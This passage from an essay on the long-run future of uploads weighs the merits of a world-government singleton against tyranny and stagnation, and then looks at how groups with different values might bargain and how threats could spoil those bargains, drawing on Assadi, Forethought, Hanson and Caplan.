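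His proposal also depends on where the violators are. A random sample would miss copies on secret computers, although a large computer centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. No one could catch colonists who left at nearly the speed of light, even if they were far fewer than 1%. Tolerance should therefore work best for small, visible changes within a settled region.

### The costs of control

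A power strong enough to stop harmful competition could also stop people from correcting its mistakes. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might become a permanent, oppressive global regime. In an essay that Assadi quotes, Bryan Caplan argues that such a regime might last because its rulers would have no foreign countries to compare themselves with and no rivals to keep up with, so they could let science and the economy stagnate. They might even prefer stagnation, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

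An uploaded tyrant could staff his police and army with loyal copies, but Forethought suggests that a later tyrant might hardly need police if he could design citizens who sincerely approved of him.

Less malicious governments might decay. Hanson points out that firms, legal systems and software tend to deteriorate with age, and a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Its rules might stay in force long after people had forgotten how to apply them sensibly.

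Whether a singleton is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how good the future would be under competition. Suppose a singleton would produce either a good future, worth 1, or a tyranny, worth 0. Someone who expected an evolutionary future to be worth 0.1 should prefer a singleton unless its chance of becoming a tyranny was above 90%. If a tyranny were worth −1, the limit would be 45%. For someone who shared Hanson's more optimistic view and valued an evolutionary future at 0.8, the limits would be 20% and 10%. Assadi leaves the value of an evolutionary future open, but disagreement about it probably explains much of the disagreement about world government.

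Assadi also warns that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future might achieve very little. The more history depends on competition, the less it depends on anyone's decisions, including a decision to control competition. This is a good reason for modesty, but past failures are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Assadi says elsewhere in the paper, nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide choice about farming, and future technology may make global choices possible. He thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination among many powers than a world government.

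### Bargaining between different values

Powers can coordinate without wanting the same things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that most people are unlikely ever to agree on what makes a future good, even after long reflection, and that trade is more promising. For example, if most people would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the minority could have all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

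Two groups with different values can also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. A minority that cares about the welfare of uploads could pay an indifferent majority to treat uploads better, as long as better treatment is cheap.

Forethought expects small gains from trade when both sides want something very specific and always want more of it. If two lineages each wanted to fill the universe with copies of themselves, for example, every galaxy that one received would be a loss to the other. This is a serious problem for uploads, since unrestrained competition may favour such lineages. Bargaining would work much better while many uploads still had ordinary human desires, most of which a single galaxy could satisfy.

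Threats could spoil the bargains. Someone who cared nothing about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover paid him. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who made them. Majority rule has a different weakness, because a majority could ban something it hardly cared about but a minority valued above everything else.

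A single ruler might not avoid these problems. If only a few people held power, it would be less likely that any of them had good values to bring to the bargaining. But Forethought also lists uncontrolled evolution as something that could prevent a good outcome even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Bargains therefore need some protection against selection, such as treaties, strong defences or a government with limited powers.

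Agreements also need to come early, because a lineage's bargaining power depends on what it has to offer. The lineage that spent a little on concerts could have bargained with the savers as an equal at the start. After 500 periods, it held only 1% of the two lineages' combined wealth and would have had to accept whatever terms the savers offered.
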